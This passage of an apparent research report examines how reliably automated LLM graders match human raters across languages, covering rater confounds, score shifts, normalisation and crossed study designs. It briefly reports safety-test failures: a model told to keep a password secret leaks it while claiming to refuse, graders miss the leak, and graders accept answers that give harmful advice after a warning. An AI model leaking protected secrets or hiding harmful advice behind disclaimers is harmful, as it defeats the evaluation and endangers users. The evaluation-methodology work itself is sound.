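*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum in July 2026, cited this as evidence that automated grading diverged from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. That summary is accurate, but the test can't be used to rank how well the grader understands each language, because raters and languages were completely confounded. Each institute organised the annotation for its own one to three languages, so a difference between Japanese and French might come from the grader, the raters, or both.

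The rating conditions also differed. Farsi had one rater, while Korean had four reviewers, who disagreed substantially on several answers and sometimes changed their minds, occasionally after seeing the grader's output. The Japanese raters could see the grader's verdicts and which model had written each answer. This probably made them agree with the grader more often, so the 18.9% may be too low.

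The Cantonese and Farsi prompt sets didn't include the prompts designed to trick the models. Those prompts produced the most disagreement in every non-English language that included them, so the disagreement figures for Cantonese and Farsi would probably have been higher with the full set.

The Japanese disagreement rate depends heavily on whether it includes disagreements about what counts as a refusal. For one of the three prompt collections, Vij and colleagues give full counts for 800 answers. The grader and the raters disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in 59 cases, or 7%. In another 159 cases, both accepted the answer, but only the raters called it a refusal. Including these raises the disagreement rate to 27%. The French raters agreed with the grader on acceptability in 97% of cases, so the 8.3% disagreement rate in the table seems to include disagreements about refusals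 too.

What counts as a refusal depends partly on convention, particularly in languages where a blunt "no" would be rude. The grader labeled far fewer responses as refusals than people did in Japanese, but significantly more in Kiswahili. It may make opposite mistakes in the two languages, or the Japanese and Kenyan raters may have applied different standards.

Across those 800 answers, the raters overturned none of the grader's 52 "unacceptable" verdicts and none of its 217 "refusal" verdicts. The grader may have been right every time, but raters who can see a strict verdict may be inclined to let it stand.

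The grader also made mistakes. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could confirm that it wasn't "Delta012", and the grader ruled that nothing had leaked. Raters from any country would call that a mistake. In the Japanese sample, the grader accepted 59 of the 111 answers that people rejected.

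Vij and colleagues also report that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and non-English evaluations came from real differences in the answers rather than the raters' subjectivity. This figure covers differences between human verdicts in two languages, so it supports their comparison of safeguards between languages but doesn't show how much of the disagreement between people and the grader came from the people.

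### Two reliable groups with different gold scores

So far, this report has mostly treated raters' disagreements as errors. But sometimes two groups disagree because they have different standards, and then adding more raters will not bring their averages together.

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called VOIR DIRE to study such cases. It contains 626 generated images, each with a question that calls for a judgement, such as how good the food seems. The images are split evenly between American and mainland Chinese scenes. Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered each question on a scale from 1 to 5.

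Raters within each group were consistent with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.86 for the American raters and 0.74 for the Chinese raters. But the correlation between the two groups' averages was −0.12, with a 95% interval of −0.20 to −0.04, and the groups' scores differed by 1.77 points on average. Correcting for attenuation barely changes the correlation, because the average of five such raters is very reliable.

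The groups agreed on what the images showed and placed them in almost the same way on a scale from Chinese to American, but they disagreed about value. For example, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable.

Within the separate categories of images, the American and Chinese ratings were weakly but positively correlated, from 0.04 to 0.39. The overall correlation is negative because it pools American and Chinese images. The Americans rated American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones on average, and the Chinese raters rated them 0.85 points lower. Pooling languages can have the same effect. Lee and colleagues interpret the negative correlation to mean that images the Americans rated higher tended to get slightly lower ratings from the Chinese group, but this was not true within the categories.

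Lee and colleagues chose many of the items to divide the groups, so −0.12 also does not estimate how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. They classed 360 of the 626 items as contested. The same disagreement appeared, but was weaker, in a small repeat with real photographs.

These items have no single gold score. Averaging all ten raters would turn a 1 from one group and a 5 from the other into a 3, which neither group would accept. A grader that gave these items a 3 would then appear highly accurate.

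A grader's measured quality also depends on which group of raters researchers compare it with. The study tested six models, three American and three Chinese. On the Chinese images, their average error was 1.83 points against the American raters and 0.94 against the Chinese raters. The models rarely gave a score of 1 or 2, which put them closer to whichever group was more generous. On these images that was the Chinese group, so the smaller error doesn't necessarily mean that the models share Chinese tastes. Telling a model to answer as an American helped only partly, and writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English made little difference.

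Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's agreement with each group of raters separately. This is usually impossible in a multilingual study, because only Spanish speakers rate the Spanish answers and only Basque speakers rate the Basque ones. If the two groups have different standards, that will look like a difference between the languages. The risk is smaller for factual or mathematical answers, because these are usually either right or wrong.

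### Comparing the grader with each rater

Calderon and colleagues propose the alternative annotator test for deciding whether a grader can replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how close the grader and that rater each are to the remaining raters.

Suppose three people give an answer 4, 4 and 2, and the grader gives it 4. If we leave out the third person, the grader matches the remaining scores exactly and the third person doesn't, so the grader wins that item. If we leave out the first person, that person and the grader are equally close to the remaining 4 and 2, so the item is a tie.

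For rater $j$, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as the rater, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both. The grader beats rater $j$ if a statistical test shows that

$$\rho_j^h - \rho_j^f < \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the grader's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for multiple tests.

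This is more demanding than a correlation in one respect, because it compares the grader with what a person would have contributed. It also gives a yes or no answer instead of a coefficient that readers have to interpret. Its weakness is that the standard depends on the raters. Suppose a grader gives the right yes-or-no verdict 75% of the time in two languages, and each of the three raters is right 90% of the time in one language and 65% in the other. If all the errors are independent, the results are as follows.

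| | Good raters | Weak raters |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater is right | 90% | 65% |
| Grader is right | 75% | 75% |
| Grader agrees with the majority of raters | 74% | 61% |
| Grader is closer to the other raters | 6% | 13% |
| Rater is closer to the other raters | 18% | 10% |
| Result with a margin of 0.1 | Fails with any number of items | Usually passes with 100 items |

The grader is equally accurate in the two languages, but plain agreement makes it look better in the language with good raters, and the alternative annotator test makes it look better in the language with weak ones. The test's larger margin for experts partly makes up for this. With a margin of 0.2, the grader would probably pass in the language with good raters too, given a few hundred items.

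The published results also show that a model can pass without high accuracy. On a dataset where crowd workers chose among 16 kinds of relationship between two words, the workers agreed with each other only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority 38% of the time and passed. On MT-Bench, which had expert raters, it matched the majority 68% of the time but did not beat any of them. The tasks are not directly comparable, since MT-Bench has only three labels and its sample was small.

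Weak raters can also make the test harder to pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that a grader is less likely to pass when raters disagree a lot, because it becomes hard to tell who is closer to the others. In the example above, raters who were right only 50% of the time would be guessing, so the test would be comparing the grader with noise. The result would be meaningless because it would depend on the margin and the number of items.

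Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible grader under their test always reproduces the raters' majority verdict or, for numerical scores, their average. If all the Basque raters overlook the same grammatical error, a grader that also overlooks it will do better than one that catches it. Like correlation with gold scores, the test relies on the raters being right as a group.

They describe a variant that accounts for each rater's quality, but the researchers need evidence of that quality that doesn't come from the raters' agreement. One source is a small set of answers with errors that specialists have confirmed, mixed into the ordinary items in every language. If the Spanish raters catch 90% of these errors and the Basque raters catch 60%, a lower correlation in Basque is no longer good evidence against the grader.

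## Score scales that differ between languages

Even with reliable raters, a grader that correlates perfectly with the gold scores in two languages can score equally good answers higher in one of them, as the earlier example with Spanish and Basque showed. A simple way to describe this is to write the score $y$ of an answer in language $l$ as

$$y = a_l + b_l q + e$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality and $e$ is random error. The slope $b_l$ is how many points the score rises when quality rises by one point. The intercept $a_l$ moves all the scores in that language up or down together. A scale shift is a difference in $a_l$.

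Psychologists have the same problem when they give one questionnaire to two groups of people. They call a test measurement invariant if people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use this definition, from a 1993 paper by Meredith, to argue against giving human personality tests to language models. It fits graders too, with languages as the groups:

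$$F(y \mid q, l) = F(y \mid q)$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of scores. Few tests fully meet this standard, so it helps to ask how much of it a particular comparison needs.

| What the two languages share | Comparison this permits |
|---|---|
| The same construct | Ranking answers or models within each language |
| Also the same slope | Comparing differences, such as whether a new model improved more in Spanish than in Basque |
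| Also the same intercept | Comparing average quality between languages |
| Also the same distribution of errors | One pass mark with the same risk of mistakes in both languages |

The construct, or what the scores measure, differs if the grader scores content in Spanish but mostly grammar in Basque. The slope differs if the grader's scores rise by 0.5 per point of quality in Spanish and by 1 in Basque. A new model that is one quality point better than the old one in both languages would then show a gain of 0.5 in Spanish and 1 in Basque. The intercepts don't affect these gains, because they cancel when one model's average is subtracted from the other's.

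The last row matters because noisier scores put more answers above a strict pass mark. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the pass mark is one point above the average, 19% of answers pass when the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 24% when their standard deviation is 1.

A questionnaire has many questions, so psychologists can estimate slopes and intercepts by comparing answers across questions. A grader usually gives only one score per answer, so researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether a difference between languages comes from the intercept or from quality. To separate the two, they need gold scores on a common scale or items known to be equally good in both languages.

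### A shift of half a standard deviation

Suppose answer quality has the same normal distribution in two languages, and the grader's scores are half a standard deviation higher in one language but otherwise identical. The correlation with the human scores is the same in both. But if 50% of answers pass in the lower-scored language, 69% pass in the other at the same pass mark.

| Share passing without the shift | Share passing with the shift |
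|---|---|
| 80% | 91% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 5% | 13% |

The gap in percentage points is largest for pass marks in the middle, but the ratio is largest for strict ones. A filter that should let through 5% of answers lets through two and a half times as many.

### The same answers in 23 languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts by having eight graders score the same 400 answers in each of 23 languages. Four were language models prompted to give a score from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers mostly use to train other models and which output a single number for each answer. The answers came from RewardBench, an English benchmark for graders, and M-RewardBench, its translation into other languages.

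The prompted graders' average scores ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues describe the shifts as 0.4 to 0.5 points, but Hindi accounts for much of that. Greek had the second-highest average, only 0.31 points above Italian.

| Language | Average of the four prompted graders | Qwen 2.5 72B | M-Prometheus 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 3.57 | 3.18 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 3.25 | 3.10 |
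| Hebrew | 3.44 | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 3.33 | 2.57 |
| English | 3.25 | 2.97 | 2.92 |
| Italian | 3.20 | 3.05 | 2.50 |

Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the Spearman correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. The relationship was weaker for the prompted graders, and individual graders can show the opposite pattern. Qwen scored the Arabic answers 0.36 points higher than the English ones, while M-Prometheus, the only one of the eight graders trained specifically for multilingual grading, scored them 0.35 points lower. A correction measured for one grader therefore shouldn't be used for another.

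The study's table classes all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource, so we can only guess how these graders would treat languages with very little text, such as Swahili or Yorùbá. For two somewhat newer graders, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored languages ranged from 0.55 to 1.28 points. Neither model is close to the best of late 2026, though Zhou and colleagues call them frontier models.

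To see how the shifts would affect decisions in practice, they set one pass mark for all languages at the median score. With the reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates averaged 33 percentage points. On a set of difficult chat prompts, it averaged 43 points across four reward models. One of these models, Skywork-LLaMA, accepted 23% of the English answers to safety prompts and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One answer, which accepted the premise of the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

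The effect behind these gaps looks minor. The paper's test statistics imply that language explained between 0.6% and 6.5% of the variance in scores, depending on the grader. A shift of that size would barely change a pooled correlation.

A difference in score scales between languages also cancels out when a grader compares two answers in the same language, so pairwise accuracy can't detect it, however high that accuracy is. Zhou and colleagues stress that accuracy stayed above 90%, but in their own results the graders' average accuracies range from 80.0% to 90.9%. One reward model picked the better chat answer 97% of the time in English and 56% of the time in Hebrew, so pairwise accuracy would at least have raised doubts about that grader.

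The results from Zhou and colleagues don't show whether the intercepts or the slopes differ. Each benchmark item has a preferred and a rejected answer, and they scored only the rejected ones, because the scores of preferred answers bunch up near the top. If a grader's scores rise less with quality in Hindi than in English, which is a difference in slope, bad answers will score higher in Hindi and excellent ones will score lower. The reward models' scores show some sign of this, with a standard deviation of 5.9 in English but only 4.7 in Hindi, Turkish and Persian. Comparing the shift between languages for rejected answers with the shift for preferred ones would help settle the question, at least for the reward models, whose scores have no upper limit.

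### Were the translations equally good?

The measurement assumes that an answer keeps its quality in translation. In *M-RewardBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) describe using Google Translate, having people evaluate the results, and removing prompts with several translation errors or with content that only works in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". Zhou and colleagues instead write that professionals translated the benchmark into every language, without machine translation.

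They also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish which of two translated answers was better. The speakers agreed with the English label 80% to 87% of the time at first and 94% to 98% after the filtering. Some of that rise came from discussing disagreements with the annotators and updating the labels. More importantly, the check covers only which answer is better. Two translated answers can keep their order while both get worse, so this check is incomplete in the same way as the check on the graders.

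Poor translation probably doesn't explain the main finding, though. It should lower scores, and machine translation tends to be worse in languages with less text, yet these languages got higher scores. Translation errors may even hide part of the shift. However, a translation program might turn an answer that people rejected for clumsy English into fluent Hindi, which could raise its score. English is also the only language with original text, so its low scores could partly reflect a preference for translated text.

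Zhou and colleagues also translated the grading instructions, so for the prompted graders both the instructions and the answers changed. The reward models received no instructions and still showed the shift, so the wording of the instructions can't be the only cause.

Translation can change individual items even when the average is stable. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave translated benchmark questions to about 100 language models and estimated each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The second property is a slope, like $b_l$ above. On maths questions in 11 languages, concordance across languages was 0.54 for the difficulty rankings and 0.19 for the slopes, where 1 means identical rankings. The difficulty rankings varied because particular questions became harder or easier in translation,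 beyond any general difference between the languages.

The study used test questions with right and wrong answers, and some of the instability may come from the models' uneven knowledge of the languages. Still, it gives reason not to assume that parallel items are equivalent. Changes in different directions partly cancel in an average over 400 answers, but they can make a comparison based on 20 answers very misleading.

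### Does uncertainty cause the shift?

It is odd that graders are more generous in languages they know less well. Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis is that a model has lower expectations when it is unsure what good text looks like. As a measure of uncertainty, they used the total surprise of the model underlying each reward model when it reads the answer:

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, c)$$

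Here $c$ is the prompt and $t_1, \dots, t_T$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer. When scores were averaged over the reward models and prompt types, languages with higher total surprise tended to have higher scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. For individual reward models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67.

They then tested whether surprise could account for the whole effect. Adding language to a regression that already included each answer's surprise improved the prediction significantly in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and prompt type, which suggests that surprise was not the full explanation. If surprise itself raised scores, more surprising answers should also score higher within a single language. They mostly did for reasoning prompts, but for chat prompts three of the four reward models tended to give them lower scores.

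Another problem with the correlation is that total surprise is hard to distinguish from length in tokens. Surprise per token was almost the same in every language (33.97 in Hebrew and 33.52 in English), but the total was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew because the model splits Hebrew text into about 2.6 times as many tokens. Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging per token hides real uncertainty, since unfamiliar languages have both more surprising content and more tokens. They may be right, but graders often prefer long answers, and a grader that treats more tokens as a longer answer would produce the same pattern.

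Other measures of uncertainty support the hypothesis to some extent. For two prompted graders, Zhou and colleagues sampled five judgements of each answer and measured how much the reasoning differed between them. Languages with more disagreement had higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. Uncertainty may therefore contribute to the shift, but the cause is unknown. Someone checking a grader can still measure the shift without explaining it.

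### Inflated scores and good answers

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) is often read as evidence of the same bias. The study compared GPT-4's scores with more than 20,000 human judgements of generated text, covering qualities such as fluency and following instructions. On scales from 0 to 2, GPT-4 gave a 2 in most cases, even when the human raters disagreed or gave lower scores. The problem was worse outside English, especially in Japanese, Chinese and Czech.

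But the texts were different in each language, and most were good. Suppose a grader always answers 2. If the gold average is 1.9 in English and 1.6 in Czech, it is 0.1 points too generous in English and 0.4 in Czech, although it treats the two languages identically. In terms of the model above, when the gold score equals quality, the average gap between grader and gold is

$$\bar y_l - \bar q_l = a_l + (b_l - 1)\,\bar q_l$$

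Unless the slope is exactly 1, this gap depends on how good the answers are. A language can therefore show more inflation just because its answers are worse.

Hada and colleagues recognised that their high agreement figures were hard to interpret because most of the ratings were positive. Their follow-up, *METAL* (2024), used GPT-4 to write deliberately good and bad summaries in ten languages, 100 per language, and three native speakers rated each one. When all three raters agreed, GPT-4's scores had nearly the same distribution as theirs, so some of the earlier inflation may have come from a lack of bad text or from unclear cases. But this only partly solved the problem, because GPT-4 often failed to write bad summaries. The raters gave 43% of the "bad" summaries the top score for task quality, compared with 55% of the good ones.

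### Equal numbers of errors in nine languages

*XQ-MEval* (2026) takes a more controlled approach to testing metrics that score machine translation. The researchers started with 102 English sentences and their human translations into nine languages, from German and French to Lao and Sinhala. GPT-4o inserted serious errors into the translations by adding information, leaving information out, changing the meaning, or leaving words in English. Native speakers threw out the errors that hadn't worked. The researchers combined the rest to make translations with one to five errors in every language, then scored them with nine metrics.

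A metric with one scale for all languages would give the same average score wherever the number of errors is the same. The researchers measured how far each metric departed from this using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the nine language averages divided by their mean). They also built artificial translation systems of known quality and checked how well each metric ranked them, before and after normalising the scores for each language.

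| Metric | Variation, one error | Variation, five errors | Kendall correlation | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 1.6% | 13.8% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| COMET-22 | 2.5% | 7.6% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| COMET-KIWI-22 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| xCOMET | 10.0% | 28.7% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| MetricX-23 | 22.8% | 24.0% | 0.83 | 0.88 |

On most of these metrics, scores fall as errors accumulate, so variation measured as a percentage of the mean can grow from one error to five even if the languages' scores are no further apart. For Chinese, xCOMET's average fell from 83 to 37, which could account for most of the increase in its variation. BLEURT's average fell only from 82 to 52 while its variation grew more than eightfold, so the languages' scores did move apart. This is a difference in slope, meaning that an extra error lowers the score by more points in some languages than in others.

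Normalising raised the correlations by only 0.01 to 0.05. This test should show only a small gain, because every artificial system translated into the same languages. A language's intercept therefore added the same amount to every system's average and couldn't change the ranking, so only differences in slope could. On real translations into German and Spanish, normalising raised one metric's correlation with human rankings from 0.45 to 0.47.

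The intercepts do matter when models cover different languages. Going by the prompted graders' averages in the study of 23 languages, a model that answered in Hindi and Italian would lead one that answered only in Italian by about 0.26 points, even if their answers were equally good.

### What normalising removes

Normalising a language's scores means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation:

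$$z = \frac{y - \bar y_l}{s_l} \qquad\text{where}\qquad \bar y_l = a_l + b_l\,\bar q_l$$

Normalising scores within each language removes the intercept, as it should, but it also removes the average quality $\bar q_l$, which should be kept. Suppose a perfectly accurate grader gives a model's Spanish answers an average of 4 and its Basque answers an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a pass mark of 3.5, 69% of the Spanish answers and 31% of the Basque ones correctly pass. After normalising, both averages are zero and any pass mark passes the same share in each language, so the model seems equally good in both, however bad its Basque is.

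The averages used for normalising must therefore come from items of equal quality. *XQ-MEval* takes them from translations with matched numbers of errors. With parallel items, average quality is the same in both languages, so if the slopes are also equal, the difference between the grader's averages estimates only the shift, which researchers can then subtract from the scores of ordinary answers. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same weakness, because it erases real differences in how much quality varies.

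Estimating the shift precisely takes a fair number of parallel items. If the differences between the grader's scores for two versions of the same answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.2 points with 100 items and 0.1 with 400. A measured shift of 0.4 from 100 items could therefore reflect a true shift anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

Zhou and colleagues subtracted each language's shift from its scores. They report that this removed all of the variance between the language averages, but that was guaranteed, since the subtraction sets every average to zero. More usefully, the average gap in acceptance rates fell from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points. They attribute the remaining gap to differences in the spread of scores and to particular answers that score differently in different languages.

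Much of the rest may be chance. There were 100 answers per language in each category, and they found that about 81% of the variance in scores was shared across languages. If scores are roughly normal, the highest and lowest of 23 acceptance rates would then typically be around ten points apart even with no real difference. Differences in spread also matter little for a pass mark in the middle of the scale, though they would matter for a strict one. However, the correction was fitted and tested on the same answers, so it would work somewhat less well on new ones.

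Subtracting a shift is equivalent to giving each language its own pass mark, so the system now has to identify the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi prompts in English text, a standard language detector labelled 44% of them as English. Under the English pass mark, 75% of the mislabelled cases passed instead of the intended 50%.

### Raters have scales too

Zhou and colleagues introduce their study with the example that a restaurant rating of 3.5 stars is excellent on the Japanese site Tabelog, while 4.5 is unremarkable on Google Maps in the United States. Raters who produce gold scores can differ in the same way, as the American and Chinese image raters did.

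Even professional raters who work in the same language and follow the same guidelines can score the same translations differently. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translations from English into German and Chinese. The raters used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), marking each error with a category and a severity. A formula then turns the errors into a score, typically by deducting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Raters who saw exactly the same translations often had quite different score distributions. After looking through the data, Riley and colleagues suspected that this was due more to differences in harshness than to mistakes. One rater might mark an error as minor that another would mark as major, which makes the usual deduction five times as large.

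Normalising each rater's scores made the ranking of translation systems more stable, and Riley and colleagues weakly recommend it. It works best when the raters have seen similar material, because then a low average probably means a harsh rater. This reasoning fails between languages because the German raters never scored Chinese translations. Normalising their scores would remove any real difference in quality between the German and Chinese translations, along with any difference in harshness.

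Their evaluation included a human translation in each language, which lost an average of 0.98 points per segment in German and 1.45 in Chinese. All seven machine translation systems that appear in both languages also lost more points in Chinese. The Chinese raters may have been harsher, or the Chinese translations may have been worse. The texts also differed, because the German documents stopped after ten segments. Riley and colleagues warn against attributing differences between the two datasets to the languages themselves.

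Shared error categories are supposed to keep score scales the same across languages. *XQ-MEval* uses them on the grounds that sentences with the same errors should get the same MQM score in any language. Marking specific errors is less subjective than rating a translation from 1 to 5, but it doesn't establish that a major error in Sinhala is as bad as a major error in French. The native speakers who checked the inserted errors looked at one language each, and nobody compared how serious the errors were across languages. Many Germans may be able to read an English phrase left in a German sentence, but the same phrase in a Lao sentence is in a different script and may be incomprehensible. A metric that deducts more for it in Lao could therefore be right.

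*XQ-MEval* uses four kinds of error, chosen because they concern meaning and are easier to compare across languages, but these make up only 46% of the errors in existing MQM data. Many other errors are harder to match. German can have grammatical gender errors that Chinese can't, and Japanese has levels of politeness with no close equivalent in English. For such errors, it is unclear what it would mean for two languages to have the same number. Shared error categories make raters more consistent within a language, but treating the categories as equivalent between languages assumes what a comparison needs to test.

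If the gold scores shift, comparing the grader with them can give the wrong answer. Suppose a set of answers is equally good in Spanish and Basque, with an average quality of 3, and both the grader and the raters are accurate in Spanish. In Basque, one or both of them are 0.4 points too generous:

| Who is too generous in Basque | Gold average in Basque | Grader's average in Basque | Measured error of the grader |
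|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 too high |
| The raters | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 too low |
| Both | 3.4 | 3.4 | None |

In the second row, an accurate grader looks harsh, and "correcting" it would introduce an error. In the third row, the grader passes the check perfectly, and both the human scores and the grader's scores would make the model look better in Basque than in Spanish.

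## Separating the grader from the raters and the items

Suppose a grader's correlation with gold scores is 0.75 in Spanish and 0.55 in Basque. In most studies, Spanish speakers score the Spanish answers and Basque speakers score the Basque ones, so the items, the raters, and how well the grader can read the text all change with the language. These differences are confounded, so we can't tell from the scores which of them produced the gap. Collecting more items in the same way would only measure the gap more precisely.

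To separate the causes, researchers have to hold at least one of them fixed while the language changes. Four designs do this, and each relies on an assumption.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel items | The content of the answers | Translation doesn't change their quality |
| Bilingual raters who score both versions | The people | They are equally competent and equally strict in both languages |
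| Several graders checked against the same gold scores | The items and the raters | The graders don't all share the same fault |
| Answers damaged in known ways | Which answer is worse | The damage is equally bad and equally visible in every language |

### How far each design gets

Parallel items, which Zhou and colleagues used in 23 languages, need no human scores, but they can't separate a grader's leniency in one language from an effect of the translation.

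A grader may also score translated text differently because translations often have a recognisable, slightly unnatural style. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes a test for this within one language. The grader chooses between a human-written or high-quality reference text and a machine back-translation of nearly the same length, and sees the pair in both orders. In one version, both texts are factually correct, so a preference should mostly reflect style. In the other, the machine-translated text also contains an error. This version is informative if the grader favours the machine's style, because style and correctness then favour different texts. The test keeps only the verdicts that stay the same when the order is reversed. This probably removes many close calls, so the remaining verdicts may overstate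 how strongly the grader prefers either style.

Having the same bilingual raters score both languages removes the risk that the Spanish scores came from generous people and the Basque scores from harsh ones, but a rater can still be stricter in one language, for example because she learned Basque at school and Spanish at home. Raters may also remember the first version of an answer when they score the second. It helps to leave a few weeks between the two versions and to have half the raters start with Spanish and half with Basque.

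Checking several graders against the same gold scores shows how much of a result depends on the grader. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 graders score the same 977 Portuguese school essays three times each. Their correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most generous and the harshest grader differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000. The essays and human scores were the same for all 12, so the difference must come from the graders, but it doesn't show which grader is right. When Sunkavalli measured severity against the graders' average instead of the human scores, the graders' order and spread stayed the same and only the zero point moved.

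Sunkavalli also had 11 of the graders score 1,400 English essays, but the study can't isolate the effect of language because the essays, human raters and scoring rules also differed between the two collections. When the instructions were reworded, the graders' ranking by severity stayed largely the same in Portuguese (a Kendall correlation of 0.89) but changed more in English (0.56). The different essays, raters or rules might explain why.

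The same design can keep the graders fixed and vary the raters. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had two different groups of professional annotators mark errors in translations for 70 language pairs, each group completing a full round. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, the graders agreed much better with one round than with the other. The translations and the graders' output were the same, so the difference came from the annotators. A study with only one round could have reported either the higher or the lower agreement as the grader's quality in Hindi.

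### A small crossed design

In a crossed design, every rater scores every item in every language. Suppose a team has 60 answers written in Spanish, pays for good Basque translations, and gives both versions to three bilingual raters and the grader. This takes 360 human scores. The average scores might be as follows.

| | Spanish versions | Basque versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
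| Rater 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Rater 3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Average of the raters | 3.3 | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| Grader | 3.4 | 3.5 | +0.1 |

Differences within a column show differences in rater severity. Rater 1 gives the Spanish answers 0.6 points more than rater 2, and since both read the same answers, answer quality can't explain the difference.

The change from Spanish to Basque mixes two things. Let $\bar q_S$ and $\bar q_B$ be the average quality of the two versions, and let $g_{sS}$ and $g_{sB}$ be the generosity of scorer $s$ in each language. If everyone's scores rise equally with quality, the change for each scorer is

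$$\bar y_{sB} - \bar y_{sS} = (\bar q_B - \bar q_S) + (g_{sB} - g_{sS})$$

The first bracket is the same for the grader and all the raters because they read the same texts, so it disappears when we subtract the raters' change from the grader's. This leaves $0.1 - (-0.4) = 0.5$. Compared with the raters, the grader is half a point more generous in Basque than in Spanish, a difference that an ordinary study can't establish.

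But the raters' change of −0.4 remains ambiguous. If the translations are 0.4 points worse and the raters are equally strict in both languages, the grader is 0.5 points too generous in Basque. If the translations are perfect and the raters are 0.4 points stricter in Basque, the grader's own shift is only 0.1. More Spanish answers or more raters of the same kind wouldn't settle this.

Translating in both directions can. Suppose the team adds 60 answers written in Basque and translated into Spanish, and for these the raters score the Basque versions 0.2 points higher. If translation lowers quality by $t$ in either direction and the raters' generosity changes by $\delta$ between Spanish and Basque,

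$$-t + \delta = -0.4 \qquad\qquad t + \delta = 0.2$$

which gives $t = 0.3$ and $\delta = -0.1$. The raters are slightly stricter in Basque, and the grader's own shift is 0.4 points. This depends on translation costing the same in both directions. If translating into Basque costs 0.4 points and translating into Spanish costs 0.2, the same averages mean that the raters didn't change at all. Still, the range of plausible answers is now much narrower.

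The crossed design also strengthens PARIKSHA's comparison between the grader's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. If the grader agrees less with people in Basque, but the same people still agree with each other about the same texts, the grader is the likely cause.

Single items are also worth checking. If all three raters give item 17 a 5 in Spanish and a 2 in Basque, the Basque translation is probably bad. A grader that also drops from 5 to 2 is then scoring correctly, even though its scores are "inconsistent across languages", while one that gives both versions a 5 has failed to detect the flaw.

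The number of raters usually limits precision more than the number of items does. If the change in strictness between languages varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the average change for three raters has a standard error of about 0.12, however many items they score.

The grading instructions also need to stay fixed. Mehrabi and colleagues compared a plain English prompt with instructions translated into the language of the text. On identical inputs, the translated instructions raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In a study that translates both the answers and the instructions, such an effect would look like a response to the answers.

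Repeating the grader's scores doesn't replace such checks. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a grader gave the same 20 responses the same scores twice, so its reliability came out as 1.000. Any grader that repeats its scores exactly gets this result, however bad it is. The later design crosses 210 responses with three wordings of the instructions. The researchers simulated 200 datasets with known sources of variation and confirmed that this design recovers them on average. Before paying raters, anyone planning a crossed study of languages can run the same kind of simulation to find out which quantities the design can't separate.

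### Same settings, different dialogues

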